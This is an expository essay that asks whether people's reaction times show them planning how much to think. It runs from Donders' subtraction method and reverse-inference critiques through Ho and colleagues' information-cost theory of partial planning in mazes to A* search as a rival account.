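# Reaction times as evidence that people plan their own thinking

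## What a reaction time measures

Reaction time, sometimes called response time, is the time between when a person can make a choice and when they respond. Psychologists have measured it since the 1860s because they can't observe a thought directly but can measure how long it takes. Most of the classic experiments timed single choices, such as pressing a key when a light comes on. A sequential choice is a series of choices in which each one changes the options and outcomes that follow, and each step has its own reaction time. These times may show when and how much a person is thinking, but it is harder to tell whether they can also show that people decide in advance how much to think.

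In *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020) showed people a blank nine-by-nine grid. When a participant pressed the spacebar, a maze appeared on the grid. Participants used the arrow keys to move a circle from the lower right corner to a goal in the upper left, which earned them 100 points, worth two cents. If someone looks at the maze for a second and a half before pressing the left arrow, that pause is the first-move time, the reaction time before the first action in a task that needs several. The person may have spent it tracing a route to the goal, hesitating between two openings, finding the right key or thinking about something unrelated.

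### The vocabulary of sequential choice

Researchers usually describe a task like this as a Markov decision process. A state is a situation the person can be in, which in the maze is the square the circle occupies. An action is something the person can do in that state, which here means pressing one of four arrow keys. A transition rule gives the state that follows each action, and in the maze the same action on the same square always leads to the same state. A reward is the value the person receives for a step. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in every state, so a complete set of directions for the maze ("on this square, go up; on that one, go left") is a policy.

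The value of a state is the total reward a person can expect from there onward under a given policy, with later rewards counting for a little less than earlier ones. When the person always acts as well as possible, and each action leads to one certain next state, value obeys a simple relation, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, s′ the state that action a leads to, R the reward for that step and γ the discount, a number below 1. Ho and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 in their model of the task and also subtracted a tenth of a point per step. Without that deduction, a square next to the goal is worth 100 points, and the starting square, which is at least 16 moves from the goal, is worth at most 100 × 0.99^15, or about 86.

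Planning means working out the consequences of possible actions from a mental model of the task before acting. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual picture of planning as a decision tree, in which the nodes are states and the arrows between them are actions. With K options at each of N steps, the tree contains K^N sequences. In a maze with four movement keys, 16 moves give about 4.3 billion. Most of those run into walls or double back, but people still don't check every branch when they solve a maze, and instead explore some of the tree and ignore the rest.

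Researchers can't see which parts of a problem people explore in their heads. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that the main method in the field has been to fit a model to people's choices and see how well it predicts them. But choices are weak evidence about effort, because two people may take the same shortest route, one after careful thought and the other by luck. Reaction times offer a second source of evidence, if there is a sound way to infer people's thinking from them.

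### How mental processes came to be timed

In *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* ("The speed of mental processes", 1868), the Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders borrowed his method from work on nerves. Johannes Müller, the leading physiologist of an earlier generation, had predicted that nobody would ever measure how fast a nerve conducts. Hermann von Helmholtz then measured it in a frog. He stimulated the nerve close to the muscle and again further away, timed the twitch in both cases, and took the difference as the time the signal needed to travel the extra distance.

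Donders wanted to measure how long thought takes. He listed twelve steps between a stimulus and a signal made by the hand, starting with the excitation of the sense organ and ending with the muscle overcoming the resistance of the signaling device. He could argue from the known speed of nerves that the mental part took less than a tenth of a second, but his data could not rule out that it took no time at all. So he decided to add another mental act to the chain and measure how much longer the whole process took.

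In the best-known version of Donders's experiment, one person called out a vowel and another repeated it as fast as possible, while an instrument traced both sounds on a rotating cylinder. Donders ran three conditions on himself in one evening. When he knew which vowel was coming, he answered in 201 milliseconds on average. When it could be any of several vowels and he had to repeat whichever he heard, he took 284. When it could be any of them but he had to repeat only one and stay silent for the rest, he took 237. By subtraction, recognising the vowel and choosing the matching response together took 83 milliseconds (284 minus 201), and recognition alone took 36 (237 minus 201), which leaves 47 for the choice.

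The subtraction works only if adding the extra act leaves everything else unchanged. Later psychologists named this assumption pure insertion, and Donders's own description gives reason to doubt it. When only one vowel called for an answer, he held his mouth in position for it and had only to breathe out, which he could not do when he might have to repeat any vowel. The 47 milliseconds therefore include the time lost by being less prepared as well as the time spent choosing. He also reported that many people found the selective condition difficult and answered when they should have kept quiet, and he threw out a whole series for a single mistake. Teachers at the University of Rochester tell their students that the selective condition sometimes even takes longer than the full choice, which makes the calculated time for choosing negative.

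In *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), the American psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed identifying the stages of a task by keeping the task the same and making parts of it harder. He called this the additive-factor method. Suppose that blurring a word adds 30 milliseconds to the time a person takes to respond to it, and that an awkward response key adds 50. If blur slows only the reading and the key slows only the response, and reading ends before responding begins, then both together should add 80 milliseconds. If they add 120, the two difficulties probably affect the same stage.

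Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, applies this reasoning to an experiment by Andries Sanders and colleagues. Sixteen people named digits drawn in dots, some clean and some degraded by stray dots, after a normal night and after a night awake in the laboratory. In one condition they gave each digit its ordinary name, and in another they said "three" for 2, "four" for 3 and so on. Sleep loss slowed responses by 17 milliseconds for clean digits and 98 for degraded ones, so sleep loss and degradation seem to act on a common stage, presumably the one that identifies the digit. Using the changed names added the same amount of time with or without sleep. Sternberg concludes that sleep loss slows recognition but does not slow the selection of a response, contrary to the common view that tiredness slows everything.

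This logic assumes that the stages follow one another without overlap and that each difficulty affects only its own stage. Additive times support these two assumptions together but do not prove them, as Sternberg (2013) explains in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, because models in which processes overlap in time can also produce additive averages. In all such models so far, he adds, the additivity still comes from separate processes influenced by separate factors, so these models weaken only the assumption that the processes take turns. Schweickert (1978), in *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method*, extended the method to tasks in which some processes run at the same time. In those tasks, difficulties that slow separate processes generally do interact, so a non-additive result no longer points to a shared stage.

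Processes may overlap when a person solves a maze, because they can work out the next turn while still pressing the last key, so neither method applies cleanly. Sternberg's practice of holding the task fixed and varying its difficulty does still apply. Ho and colleagues gave each person 50 mazes with the same rules and changed only the layout.

### What the pause contains

Donders's twelve steps reduce to four parts: perceiving the maze, thinking about it, preparing a movement and making it. Thinking time is what remains after subtracting the time spent on perception and on preparing and making the movement. In Donders's vowel task, thinking took 83 milliseconds and everything else took 201. Someone who perceives mazes slowly or has a stiff hand will therefore have a longer reaction time, even without thinking for longer.

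Some of the pause may not be processing at all. Wong, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017), in *Reaction times can reflect habits rather than computations*, cite earlier work in which people under strict time limits could react about 80 milliseconds faster before their accuracy began to fall. They attribute part of this extra time to habit. In one of their experiments, people practised hitting a target that moved away from them, which rewarded an early start. Afterwards they began reaching for stationary targets about 22 milliseconds sooner than before, with no detectable loss of accuracy. In another, people steered a hand movement around barriers, with or without a line on the screen showing the path. Those who began with the line started moving after 297 milliseconds, and those who began without it after 350. When the groups swapped, the people who now had the line took 337 milliseconds and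 the people who had lost it took 335. Wong and colleagues argue from the shape of the movements that the people newly given the line used it and had less to work out, but they still waited about as long as before.

These effects are tens of milliseconds in movements that start within a third of a second, so they probably matter less for a pause of a second or more. They still matter in an experiment with 50 mazes in a row, because a person can settle into a rhythm, and the pause before the thirtieth maze partly depends on the previous 29 mazes.

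Researchers want to learn from the pause how much a person thinks and when. Suppose one person studies a maze for three seconds and then runs the whole route without stopping. Another looks for one second, sets off, and stops for a second at each of two junctions. Both pause for three seconds in total, but the first person takes three times as long to make the first move. A researcher who recorded only first-move times would think the second person had planned less, when that person may only have planned later.

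People also do some of their thinking outside the timed period. Kuperwajs and colleagues list studies in which people seem to plan when they receive a reward or while they rest between trials. The blank grid in the maze task prevents some of this, because people can't plan a route before the walls appear.

### Slow because careful, or slow because close

The most serious difficulty is that studies of planning can rely on reverse inference, which means reasoning back from an observed reaction time to the mental process that produced it. It is reasonable to predict that more planning will take more time, but inferring more planning from a long time fails whenever something else can lengthen it. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) criticized a popular example, in which many researchers had taken quick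 choices to be intuitive and slow choices to be deliberate. They gave a simpler explanation, that people choose slowly between things they like about equally and quickly when one is clearly better.

They illustrate the problem with drinks. An experimenter who wants to know whether people intuitively favour ale or bourbon offers them a series of pairs of one ale and one bourbon. If the ales happen to be good and the bourbons poor, most of the easy, and therefore fast, choices will be for ale, so ale will look like the intuitive option. The result reverses if the bourbons are better.

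Krajbich and colleagues found the same thing in choices about money. In a dictator game, 25 people each made 70 choices between a split that favoured themselves and one that was more generous to a stranger. Selfish choices took 2,822 milliseconds and generous ones 3,100. People chose the selfish split 64% of the time, so more of the easy choices were selfish. The researchers estimated how much each person valued the stranger's money and used this to work out how strongly that person should prefer one split over the other. Once they took strength of preference into account, the difference in time disappeared, so it need not mean that generosity takes more effort.

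Krajbich and colleagues could also make a difference in reaction time appear by changing which trials they analyzed. In a data set where 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger sum later, choosing the immediate money took about as long as choosing to wait. When the researchers dropped the trials in which waiting was the more attractive offer, choices of the immediate money became reliably faster, at 1,152 milliseconds against 1,257 for choices to wait.

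The most telling test was a public-goods game, in which four people each decide how much of a sum to put into a common pot that pays out to all of them. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak had found that quick deciders gave more, and concluded that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues ran the game with 175 people and changed only the payoff. When each unit in the pot returned 0.3 units to every member, so that giving was expensive, the faster half gave 14% of their money and the slower half 38%. When each unit returned 0.9, the faster half gave 70% and the slower half 58%. Whether quick deciders gave more therefore depended on the payoff the experimenter chose. Rand came to a similar view. In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) argue that conflict between the options drives decision times, and that middling contributions take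 longer than either extreme.

Krajbich and colleagues object only to inferring what kind of thinking people used from a correlation with reaction time. They do not deny that people may lean towards generosity, and their results do not bear directly on experiments that impose time pressure.

In a maze, too, a longer pause could mean that people planned further or only that they found the first moves hard to tell apart. Krajbich and colleagues studied matters of taste, but a maze has a shortest route, so the counterpart to strength of preference is the gap in value between the best first move and the next best. Suppose going left reaches the goal in 16 moves and going up reaches it in 18. With the discount of 0.99, the two moves are worth 86.0 and 84.3 points, a gap of 1.7. In another maze, going up takes 26 moves, so it is worth 77.8 points and the gap is 8.2. A longer pause before the maze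 with the small gap could have either explanation, and the two are harder to separate here than in a choice between drinks, because a person has to trace part of the route before they can see the gap.

### Planning, and planning to plan

Ho and colleagues ask which of two claims the reaction times support. The weaker claim is that people plan their actions by working out where their moves lead before making them, and that harder mazes take longer. Few psychologists would dispute this. The stronger claim is that people also plan their planning, which is called meta-planning. On this view, a person decides how much to work out now, about which parts of the maze, and what to leave until later, based on the maze's layout. The result is a partial plan, which settles some future choices in detail and leaves others open.

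A maze might have a fork at the start and a tangle of passages near the goal that every route has to cross. The tangle makes the maze hard but doesn't affect which way to turn at the fork. A person who plans the whole route first will pause for a long time and then move quickly. Someone who plans their own thinking will ignore the tangle at first, choose a direction at the fork after a short look, and stop to think when they reach the tangle.

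A short first pause and a long later one would fit meta-planning, but they can also occur without it. A person who always looks three squares ahead, whatever the maze, will also reach the tangle unprepared and stop there, without having decided anything about planning. The same may happen to a person who thinks only until one option stands out. Evidence accumulation models describe choice in roughly this way, with noisy support for the options building up until it reaches a threshold and triggers the response.

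More specifically, meta-planning predicts that the depth of the first look should change with the layout. If a distant doorway determines which first move is right, people should look as far as the doorway before they set off. If it makes no difference to the first move, they should leave it for later, even if the maze as a whole is just as difficult. Someone with a fixed habit of looking three squares ahead would look equally far in both mazes. Ho and colleagues measure how much thinking each maze requires at the start by its planning cost, which is how far the best partial plan departs from choosing at random. The test is whether planning cost still helps to predict first-move times in a statistical model that already includes measures of ordinary planning, such as the length of the shortest route or the number of squares that a standard search algorithm examines.

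## A theory of planning how much to plan

Ho and colleagues presented their theory at the 2020 AAAI conference in *People Do Not Just Plan, They Plan to Plan*. The preprint is titled *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*. They begin with a person packing a bag three hours before a flight. The person intends to finish packing and take a car to the airport, but has not thought about which car service to use or how to walk from security to the gate. The walk matters, because packing is pointless if the person misses the flight, but it doesn't affect how to pack, so the person can plan it later. The theory turns this intuition into an optimisation problem, and solving it for a maze gives the maze's planning cost.

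### Real squares and simulated squares

The theory starts from the Bellman equation, which is easier to modify when split into two lines:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ V(s′)

V(s) = max over actions a of Q(s, a)

Q is the value of taking a particular action. The second line assumes that the person always finds the best action without any time or effort. Ho and colleagues keep the first line and replace the second.

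The theory distinguishes the real state s, where the person is, from simulated states x, which the person only thinks about. In the airport example, the bedroom is the real state and the gate is a simulated one. A plan for a simulated state depends on where the person is when making it, so it has the form π(a | x; s), the probability that someone now at s plans to take action a on reaching x. From the bedroom, the plan for the corridor after security may give left and right equal odds, but from the security line it may be exact. When x is the real state, π(a | s; s) is the plan for the next move.

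The theory allows people to be vague about what they will do, but it assumes that the maze they simulate has the same squares, walls and rewards as the real one. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) later considered whether people simplify the problem itself, in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*.

How definite the plan is at each simulated state depends on a number called the inverse temperature, β(x; s), which can be zero or anything above it. The name comes from statistical physics, where hot particles spread over all their possible states and cold ones settle into the state of lowest energy. Three equations turn the inverse temperatures into a plan:

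π(a | x; s) = exp[β(x; s) Q(x, a; s)] / sum over actions b of exp[β(x; s) Q(x, b; s)]

V(x; s) = sum over actions a of π(a | x; s) Q(x, a; s)

Q(x, a; s) = R(x, a) + γ V(x′; s)

The first equation is the softmax rule. If β is zero, all four moves have the same probability, and as β grows, the probability concentrates on the best one. The second equation computes a square's value by averaging over the planned moves, whereas the Bellman equation takes the maximum. The third links the squares. If the plan is vague at x′, the simulated person moves more randomly there, so every move that leads to x′ looks less valuable. Ho and colleagues describe the inverse temperature β as the attention a person pays to a state while making the plan. Choosing a β for every simulated state produces a partial plan, and they call the whole procedure soft planning.

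### One square by hand

Suppose a square has four moves worth 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the inverse temperature is 2. The softmax rule gives the best move a weight of exp(2), or 7.39, and each of the others a weight of exp(0), or 1. The weights add up to 10.39, so the best move has a probability of 7.39/10.39, about 0.71, and each of the others about 0.10.

The random default gives each move a probability of 0.25. Ho and colleagues measure a plan's cost against this default with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for each action multiplies the planned probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the default probability, and then adds up the results:

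0.71 × ln(0.71/0.25) + 3 × 0.096 × ln(0.096/0.25) ≈ 0.74 − 0.28 ≈ 0.47

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Choosing a move with certainty requires ln(1/0.25), or 1.39 nats, which is exactly 2 bits because two yes-or-no questions pick out one move in four. At an inverse temperature of 2, a person gets about 70% of the attainable value with about a third of the information that certainty requires. The table shows the same square at other settings. Its last column subtracts half a point from the expected value for each nat used.

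| Inverse temperature | Probability of the best move (also the expected value) | Cost in nats | Value minus half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.27 | 0.35 |
| Certain choice | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.31 |

Early nats improve the choice more than later ones. The first 0.12 nats nearly double the chance of the best move, while the last 0.12 raise it only from 0.98 to 1. When each nat subtracts half a point, the best inverse temperature is 2. For a single choice, the best inverse temperature is always one divided by the number of points each nat subtracts.

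For a whole maze, Ho and colleagues work out this divergence at every simulated square and add the results:

C = sum over simulated states x of the divergence of π(· | x; s) from the default at x

Squares where the plan is random add nothing to the total, so C counts only the squares that the person has thought about.

### The nested objective

The inverse temperatures are now the quantities to choose. For each real state, the best partial plan is the one that maximizes this expression:

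V_λ(s) = max over β(·; s) of { sum over actions a of π(a | s; s) Q_λ(s, a) − λC }

Q_λ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ V_λ(s′)

The weight λ is the number of points deducted per nat. This is still a Bellman equation, but a person sets the inverse temperatures instead of picking an action directly. The resulting soft plan gives the probabilities of the next move, and the deduction covers the whole plan.

The formula uses two kinds of value. Q is a move's value under the partial plan, in which the person may blunder at squares they have not thought about. Q_λ is the move's actual value, given that the person will plan again on reaching the next square. Q determines the plan, and Q_λ is used to evaluate it.

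A fork shows how the two work together. Suppose going left leads to the square in the example above, where one move is worth 1 and the others nothing, and going up leads to a certain 0.5. (Ignore the discount.) If the person leaves the left-hand square blank, its simulated value is 0.25, so going up looks better. That is a mistake, because on reaching the left-hand square they could stop, think and collect nearly 1. To avoid it, they only have to think about that square until the right move there has a simulated probability of just over a half, which takes about 0.14 nats. Left then looks slightly better than up, and a high inverse temperature at the fork turns this slight advantage into a firm choice, which takes no more than 1.39 nats. Now suppose going up is worth only 0.1. Left looks better even if the person imagines moving at random afterwards. The best partial plan therefore leaves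 the left-hand square blank, even though it is just as hard as before, because thinking about it would no longer change the first move.

Because V_λ already includes a penalty for future planning, the theory also allows someone to prefer a slightly longer route that needs less thought. An earlier paper, *Look-Ahead Relevant Information* (van Dijk and Polani, 2011), explored the similar idea that a present choice can reduce the information an agent must process later.

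Obstacles raise the planning cost because they make a blank plan misleading. On an open grid, someone who imagines moving at random still reaches the goal sooner from nearby squares, so even a nearly blank plan ranks the first moves correctly. *Optimal planning to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019), which presents an earlier version of the theory, compared a small open grid with one that had penalty squares. The goal was worth 10 points, each penalty square subtracted 5, and λ was 0.01. From the lower left corner, the best plan for the grid with obstacles was more specific and had a higher planning cost.

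### Four rooms

Ho and colleagues then ran the 2020 version on Four Rooms, a standard reinforcement learning test problem in which four rooms connect through narrow doorways. The goal, in the upper right corner, was worth 100 points. The step cost (0.1 points) and the discount (0.99) matched the maze model, and λ was again 0.01.

At that rate, planning a certain choice at one square subtracts about 0.014 points, much less than a single wasted step. A person therefore has reason to leave a square blank only when thinking about it would hardly improve the next move. Ho and colleagues examined the best partial plans from three positions and found that they were more detailed for squares close ahead on the path than for distant ones. The plans were also detailed at the doorways on the way to the goal, because the value of the next move depends on getting through them. Someone who imagines wandering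 at random seldom finds a one-square gap, so unless the plan is definite at the doorway, the reward on the other side barely affects the simulated values in the room where the person stands.

They also grouped the squares by how similar their partial plans were. The three largest groups were the room with the goal and two others, each made up of one intermediate room and half of the starting room. These groups resemble what reinforcement learning researchers call "options", ready-made routines such as "leave by the north door". Nobody had put rooms into the model, so this is a good sign that the objective captures something about how a problem divides into parts. However, this is a simulation with one set of parameters, and it shows what an ideal planner with these costs would do. People may or may not plan the same way.

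By repeating the calculation with different values of λ, Ho and colleagues traced the best combinations of reward and planning cost available from the lower left square. These form a curve called a Pareto frontier. A person on the curve can get more reward only by planning more. A person below it could get more reward without planning more, or plan less without giving up reward. Combinations beyond the curve are impossible. Information theory has a similar curve for compressing an image or a sound, where storing fewer bits means accepting more distortion.

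To find the best plans, Ho and colleagues wrote a program that starts with random inverse temperatures for every pair of real and simulated squares. It computes the resulting soft plans by sweeping through the squares 100 times, so that the value of the goal can spread across the maze. It then computes the cost of each plan, the value of following it, and how a small change in each inverse temperature would affect the total. It adjusts all the inverse temperatures slightly in the direction that improves the total, and repeats the procedure 200 times. This method needs a cost that changes smoothly with the probabilities, which is one reason Ho and colleagues give for using the divergence. Because the program starts from random values and makes small changes, it can settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, so the computed costs are approximations to the theory's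 optimum.

### Where the cost comes from

The idea of measuring decisions in bits is older than this theory. In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* (2011), Tishby and Polani imagine a maze in which every junction is a roundabout, so each decision is a binary choice between taking an exit and carrying on. A route is then a string of zeros and ones, and its complexity can be measured by the length of the shortest string that reaches the goal. For probabilistic choices, the equivalent measure is the average number of bits needed to specify the future relative to a prior expectation. Tishby and Polani call this quantity information-to-go, by analogy with the reward still to come, and show that a recursion much like Bellman's can compute it. In their example, an agent loses a point for every step it takes to reach the far corner of a maze. With very little information it walks almost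 at random, and its route gets shorter as it is allowed more.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derived the logarithm from three assumptions about the cost of moving from one state of knowledge to another. The cost depends only on the probability of the new state given the old one, it is higher for less probable states, and it is additive, so learning two things in succession has the same total cost as learning them together. The only function that satisfies all three is a constant times the negative logarithm of the probability. In their physical version, a piston confines a gas molecule to a fraction p of a box's volume, which requires work proportional to −log p.

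From this they showed that the softmax rule gives the best compromise between expected reward and information cost, which is why the best inverse temperature in the worked example was one divided by the information cost per nat. They extended the result to decision trees, with a separate inverse temperature at each branching point, so the main parts of soft planning existed by 2012. Ho and colleagues added the idea of optimizing all these inverse temperatures again from each real state, including the cost of thinking about every simulated state.

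### Why information should take time

Ho and colleagues assume that first-move time reflects the cost of encoding a partial plan, since the cost measure itself is not in units of time. They take this practice from Ortega and Stocker's *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016). Ortega and Stocker gave people puzzles with different time limits and compared their choices with the information-cost model.

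The assumption is plausible, but it can be made precise in several conflicting ways. Ortega and Braun allow effort to be measured in dollars, time or any other unit, with a conversion factor between bits and effort that differs from system to system. For example, fixing one bit by turning a train around takes more work than fixing one bit by turning over a coin. Similarly, the time needed per nat may differ between participants, or for the same participant on different days. The theory can therefore predict which mazes should take longer but not how long any of them should take.

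One way to connect information with time is to suppose that people search at random. Ortega and Braun describe someone who draws numbered balls from an urn, puts each one back and remembers the largest number so far. More draws give a better result, with diminishing returns. With balls numbered 1 to 10 and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, it is best to stop after about 35 draws. They prove that as the number of draws grows, the distribution of the best item found approaches a softmax whose inverse temperature, β, corresponds to the number of draws. They also show that decision time in evidence accumulation models is proportional to β, so on this account thinking time should increase with β.

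*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun, Dyer and colleagues, 2015) instead connects the cost to search as the logarithm of the expected number of samples. Someone who draws moves at random until the one right move in four comes up needs four draws on average, and ln 4 is 1.39. Someone who draws moves for two squares at once, and accepts only the right pair, needs 16 draws on average. The logarithm of 16 is 2.77, twice the cost of one square, so the costs add up as the theory requires. But a person who settles one square before starting the next needs only eight draws. People probably work more like that, in which case time would grow more slowly than the cost measure implies. Ho and colleagues compare the cost with the logarithm of the reaction time, so in their analysis each additional nat multiplies the time by a constant factor. That fits a search for complete plans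 better than a search for one square at a time.

These accounts can differ a lot in size, though they agree on order. In the worked example, raising the inverse temperature from 5 to 10 doubles the thinking time if time follows β, yet adds only 0.12 nats to the cost. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) examines several cost functions besides the divergence. It proves that when someone has a larger divergence budget and uses it optimally, every other admissible measure of cost rises too. This result applies to a single choice, but not to comparisons between a little thought about many squares and a lot of thought about one, which is how mazes differ. Ho and colleagues treat the softmax mainly as a convenient way to describe partial plans, and leave its interpretation as a search process for later work.

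The theory also differs from the usual picture of slow decisions. When two moves are equally good, it takes less planning to allow either than to single one out. At an inverse temperature of 2, four moves worth 1, 1, 0 and 0 require 0.33 nats of planning, compared with 0.47 if only one move is worth 1. The most definite sensible plan requires 0.69 nats in the first case and 1.39 in the second. So if nothing else changes, the theory predicts shorter thinking for close calls, whereas people choosing between drinks or sums of money take longer over them. The theory predicts longer thinking for a close call only if telling the options apart requires looking at more squares and the difference between them is large enough to justify it.

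### A random default and an equal sum

Ho and colleagues measure from a random default because it involves few assumptions and because earlier work had used it. They add that the theory allows other defaults. The choice matters because a default describes what a person would do without thinking, and people seldom choose at random among four directions. Every maze in the experiment led to the upper left corner, so anyone who has solved a few of them will tend to move up and left.

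Suppose a person's default gives a probability of 0.4 each to up and left, and 0.1 each to down and right. A definite plan to go left then requires ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, of planning, and one to go right requires ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. With the random default, each requires 1.39. A maze that requires a detour away from the goal would therefore take this person more planning than Ho and colleagues calculate, and a direct one would take less.

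Other researchers derive the default from behaviour. Tishby and Polani use the agent's average behaviour over all squares. *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck* (2024) measures the information a movement requires by the mutual information between what a person senses and what they do, which is also a comparison with average behaviour. The average gives the lowest value of any possible default, including randomness. It is probably also more realistic than random behaviour for someone solving mazes in a row, although it requires an estimate of people's habits.

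The default is also the same at every step, so the theory counts the planning for the remaining route again at each square, even if the person worked out the whole route at the first. For a route of 16 squares with a definite choice at each, counting the planning once gives a penalty of about 22 nats. Counting it again at every step for the squares that remain gives about 189. This is a strong assumption, and the prediction that people put off planning depends on it. If plans lasted, each square on the route would be counted once whether the person planned it early or late, and the penalty would give them little reason to wait. Ho and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that detailed plans use memory as well as time, and keeping a long route in mind probably does take some effort. But that effort need not make the first pause longer. For their second experiment, which moved people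 unexpectedly to another part of the maze, they use a different default and measure the new plan against the old one.

The remaining assumption is that every simulated square counts equally. This makes sense if a plan is like a table with a separate instruction for each square, because the information in independent entries adds up. It makes less sense if the burden of planning a decision depends on how likely people are to face it. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) weights the divergence for each state by the state's probability, and Tishby and Polani's measure also averages over the paths an agent will probably take. Suppose a person has a one-in-ten chance of passing through the square from the worked example. Thinking about it at an inverse temperature of 2 raises its value by 0.46, which adds only 0.046 to the value of setting off in that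 direction. The penalty for that thinking is 0.47 nats under the equal sum and 0.047 under the weighted sum. The equal sum therefore discourages planning for unlikely squares, and this may account for some of the concentration of detail on the path in Four Rooms.

### The regress objection

Ortega and Braun raise an objection to their own theory. If thinking uses limited resources, deciding how much to think should use them too, and finding the best partial plan seems harder than just solving the maze. A person with limited resources would have to solve a constrained optimisation problem, which is more complex than the unconstrained one that a perfectly rational person solves. If the theory then accounts for the resources used to solve the constrained problem, it needs another layer of planning to manage them, and so on without end.

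The program in Ho and colleagues' paper shows how much more work meta-planning can take than ordinary planning. In a nine-by-nine grid with every square open, ordinary planning has to find the values of 81 squares. Meta-planning has to set an inverse temperature for every pair of real and simulated squares, which makes 6,561. It runs for 200 rounds, and each round repeats, for every real square, the 100 sweeps that would be enough to solve the maze. That makes about 16,000 times as much work. The program also needs the true value of each move to grade a partial plan, so it solves the maze many times over before it finds how little planning is enough. Nobody does this in the second or two before pressing a key, and λC doesn't include any of this work.

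The standard reply is that the theory describes what people achieve, not how they achieve it. Ortega and Braun write that the decision-maker "must not be able to reason about his constraints". He searches until his resources run out, and an outside observer of many of his choices finds that they match the optimal compromise. Ortega and Stocker likewise say that people act "as if" they were making this compromise. Tishby and Polani make the related point that their calculation uses complete knowledge of the maze, which the agent need not have.

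This reply works well for a single choice, because random search with a fixed budget could produce softmax probabilities without anyone optimizing anything. It is less convincing for a partial plan. In Ho and colleagues' theory, a person attends more to the maze's doorway than to the tangle behind it. A searcher who just continues until time runs out has no reason to favour the doorway, so something has to direct the search. It could be a simple rule, such as looking for narrow gaps on the way to the goal, or a habit learned over many earlier problems, which would spread the effort of learning over all of them. Some artificial agents learn when to plan over many problems in this way.

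The reply also weakens the claim that reaction times show people planning their own thinking. If the theory describes only the result, a person with a good habit fits it as well as a person who considers the maze and decides how far to look. If it describes the steps people take, it would support the claim, but it would also have to explain how people manage such a demanding calculation. Ho and colleagues call their account normative, meaning that it describes how an agent ought to plan when planning takes effort, but they also conclude that people plan their planning. That conclusion needs evidence about the process, because a good habit could also make reaction times match the effort planning requires.

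## Rival accounts of sequential choice and the times they predict

Mechanisms other than habit and meta-planning could also make people pause longer before some mazes than others. Searching for a route takes longer in some layouts, and people are slower to choose between options that look alike and to start a long sequence of movements. None of these effects requires people to decide how much to think, so reaction times support Ho and colleagues' stronger claim only where the other mechanisms predict different times.

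### Search by a fixed rule

A* search, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, is the standard algorithm for finding a shortest route. In a maze, it keeps a list of squares it has reached but not yet examined. For each one, it adds the number of moves taken to get there to an estimate of the moves remaining, such as the distance to the goal with the walls ignored. It repeatedly examines the square with the lowest total and adds that square's neighbours to the list, stopping when the goal has the lowest total. The route is guaranteed to be a shortest one because ignoring the walls never overestimates the remaining distance.

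Here is a small maze with three walls:

| Goal | E | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| wall | wall | wall | B |
| Y | X | Start | A |

The only way to the goal is to go right, up the side and back along the top, which takes six moves. X and Y form a dead end. X is one move from the start and, ignoring the walls, three from the goal, so its total is 4. A is one move from the start and five from the goal, so its total is 6. A* therefore looks left before it looks right:

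| Order | Square | Moves so far | Moves left, ignoring walls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | X | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Y | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | B | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | C | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | D | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | E | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The algorithm examines eight squares before it reaches the goal. If a wall filled X, it would examine only six, although the route and the key presses would be the same.

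Someone who searched like this would pause for as long as it took to examine the squares, so the pause would depend on the layout. But they would never decide how much to think, because the search always runs until it finds the whole route. This account and meta-planning predict different pauses when a dead end points towards the goal. In a larger maze, A* examines every square of such a dead end whose total is lower than the length of the true route, so a longer dead end means a longer pause. In the partial-plan theory, a person can leave the dead end blank and still choose A over X, because someone who imagines wandering at random already reaches the goal sooner from A than from X. Making the dead end longer only makes X look worse, so meta-planning predicts little or no extra pause.

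The speed of mental simulation gives a rough check on how much people could search. Kuperwajs and colleagues report two estimates from recordings of brain activity. In fast sequences, the brain moves from one simulated state to the next in 40 to 200 milliseconds. A slower process, which they think is closer to the conscious experience of planning, takes about 800 milliseconds per state. Simulating the eight squares above would take 0.3 to 1.6 seconds at the fast rates and 6.4 seconds at the slow one. In one experiment in *A weighted constraint satisfaction approach to human goal-directed decision making*, people chose routes that had both immediate and later advantages. They picked the best initial direction 92% of the time, with a median planning time of 1.34 seconds. At 800 milliseconds per state, that is too short to simulate two steps, so if people searched step by step, they either did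 it fast or searched very little.

Depth-limited search, a simpler method, stops after a fixed number of moves and scores each square it has reached by its distance from the goal, ignoring walls. In the small maze, a person who looks two moves ahead compares Y, two moves from the goal, with B, four moves away, and turns left into the dead end. A person who looks three moves ahead without doubling back discovers the dead end. If people search this way, the pause depends only on how many open squares lie within the limit, and they make more mistakes when the decisive wall is beyond it.

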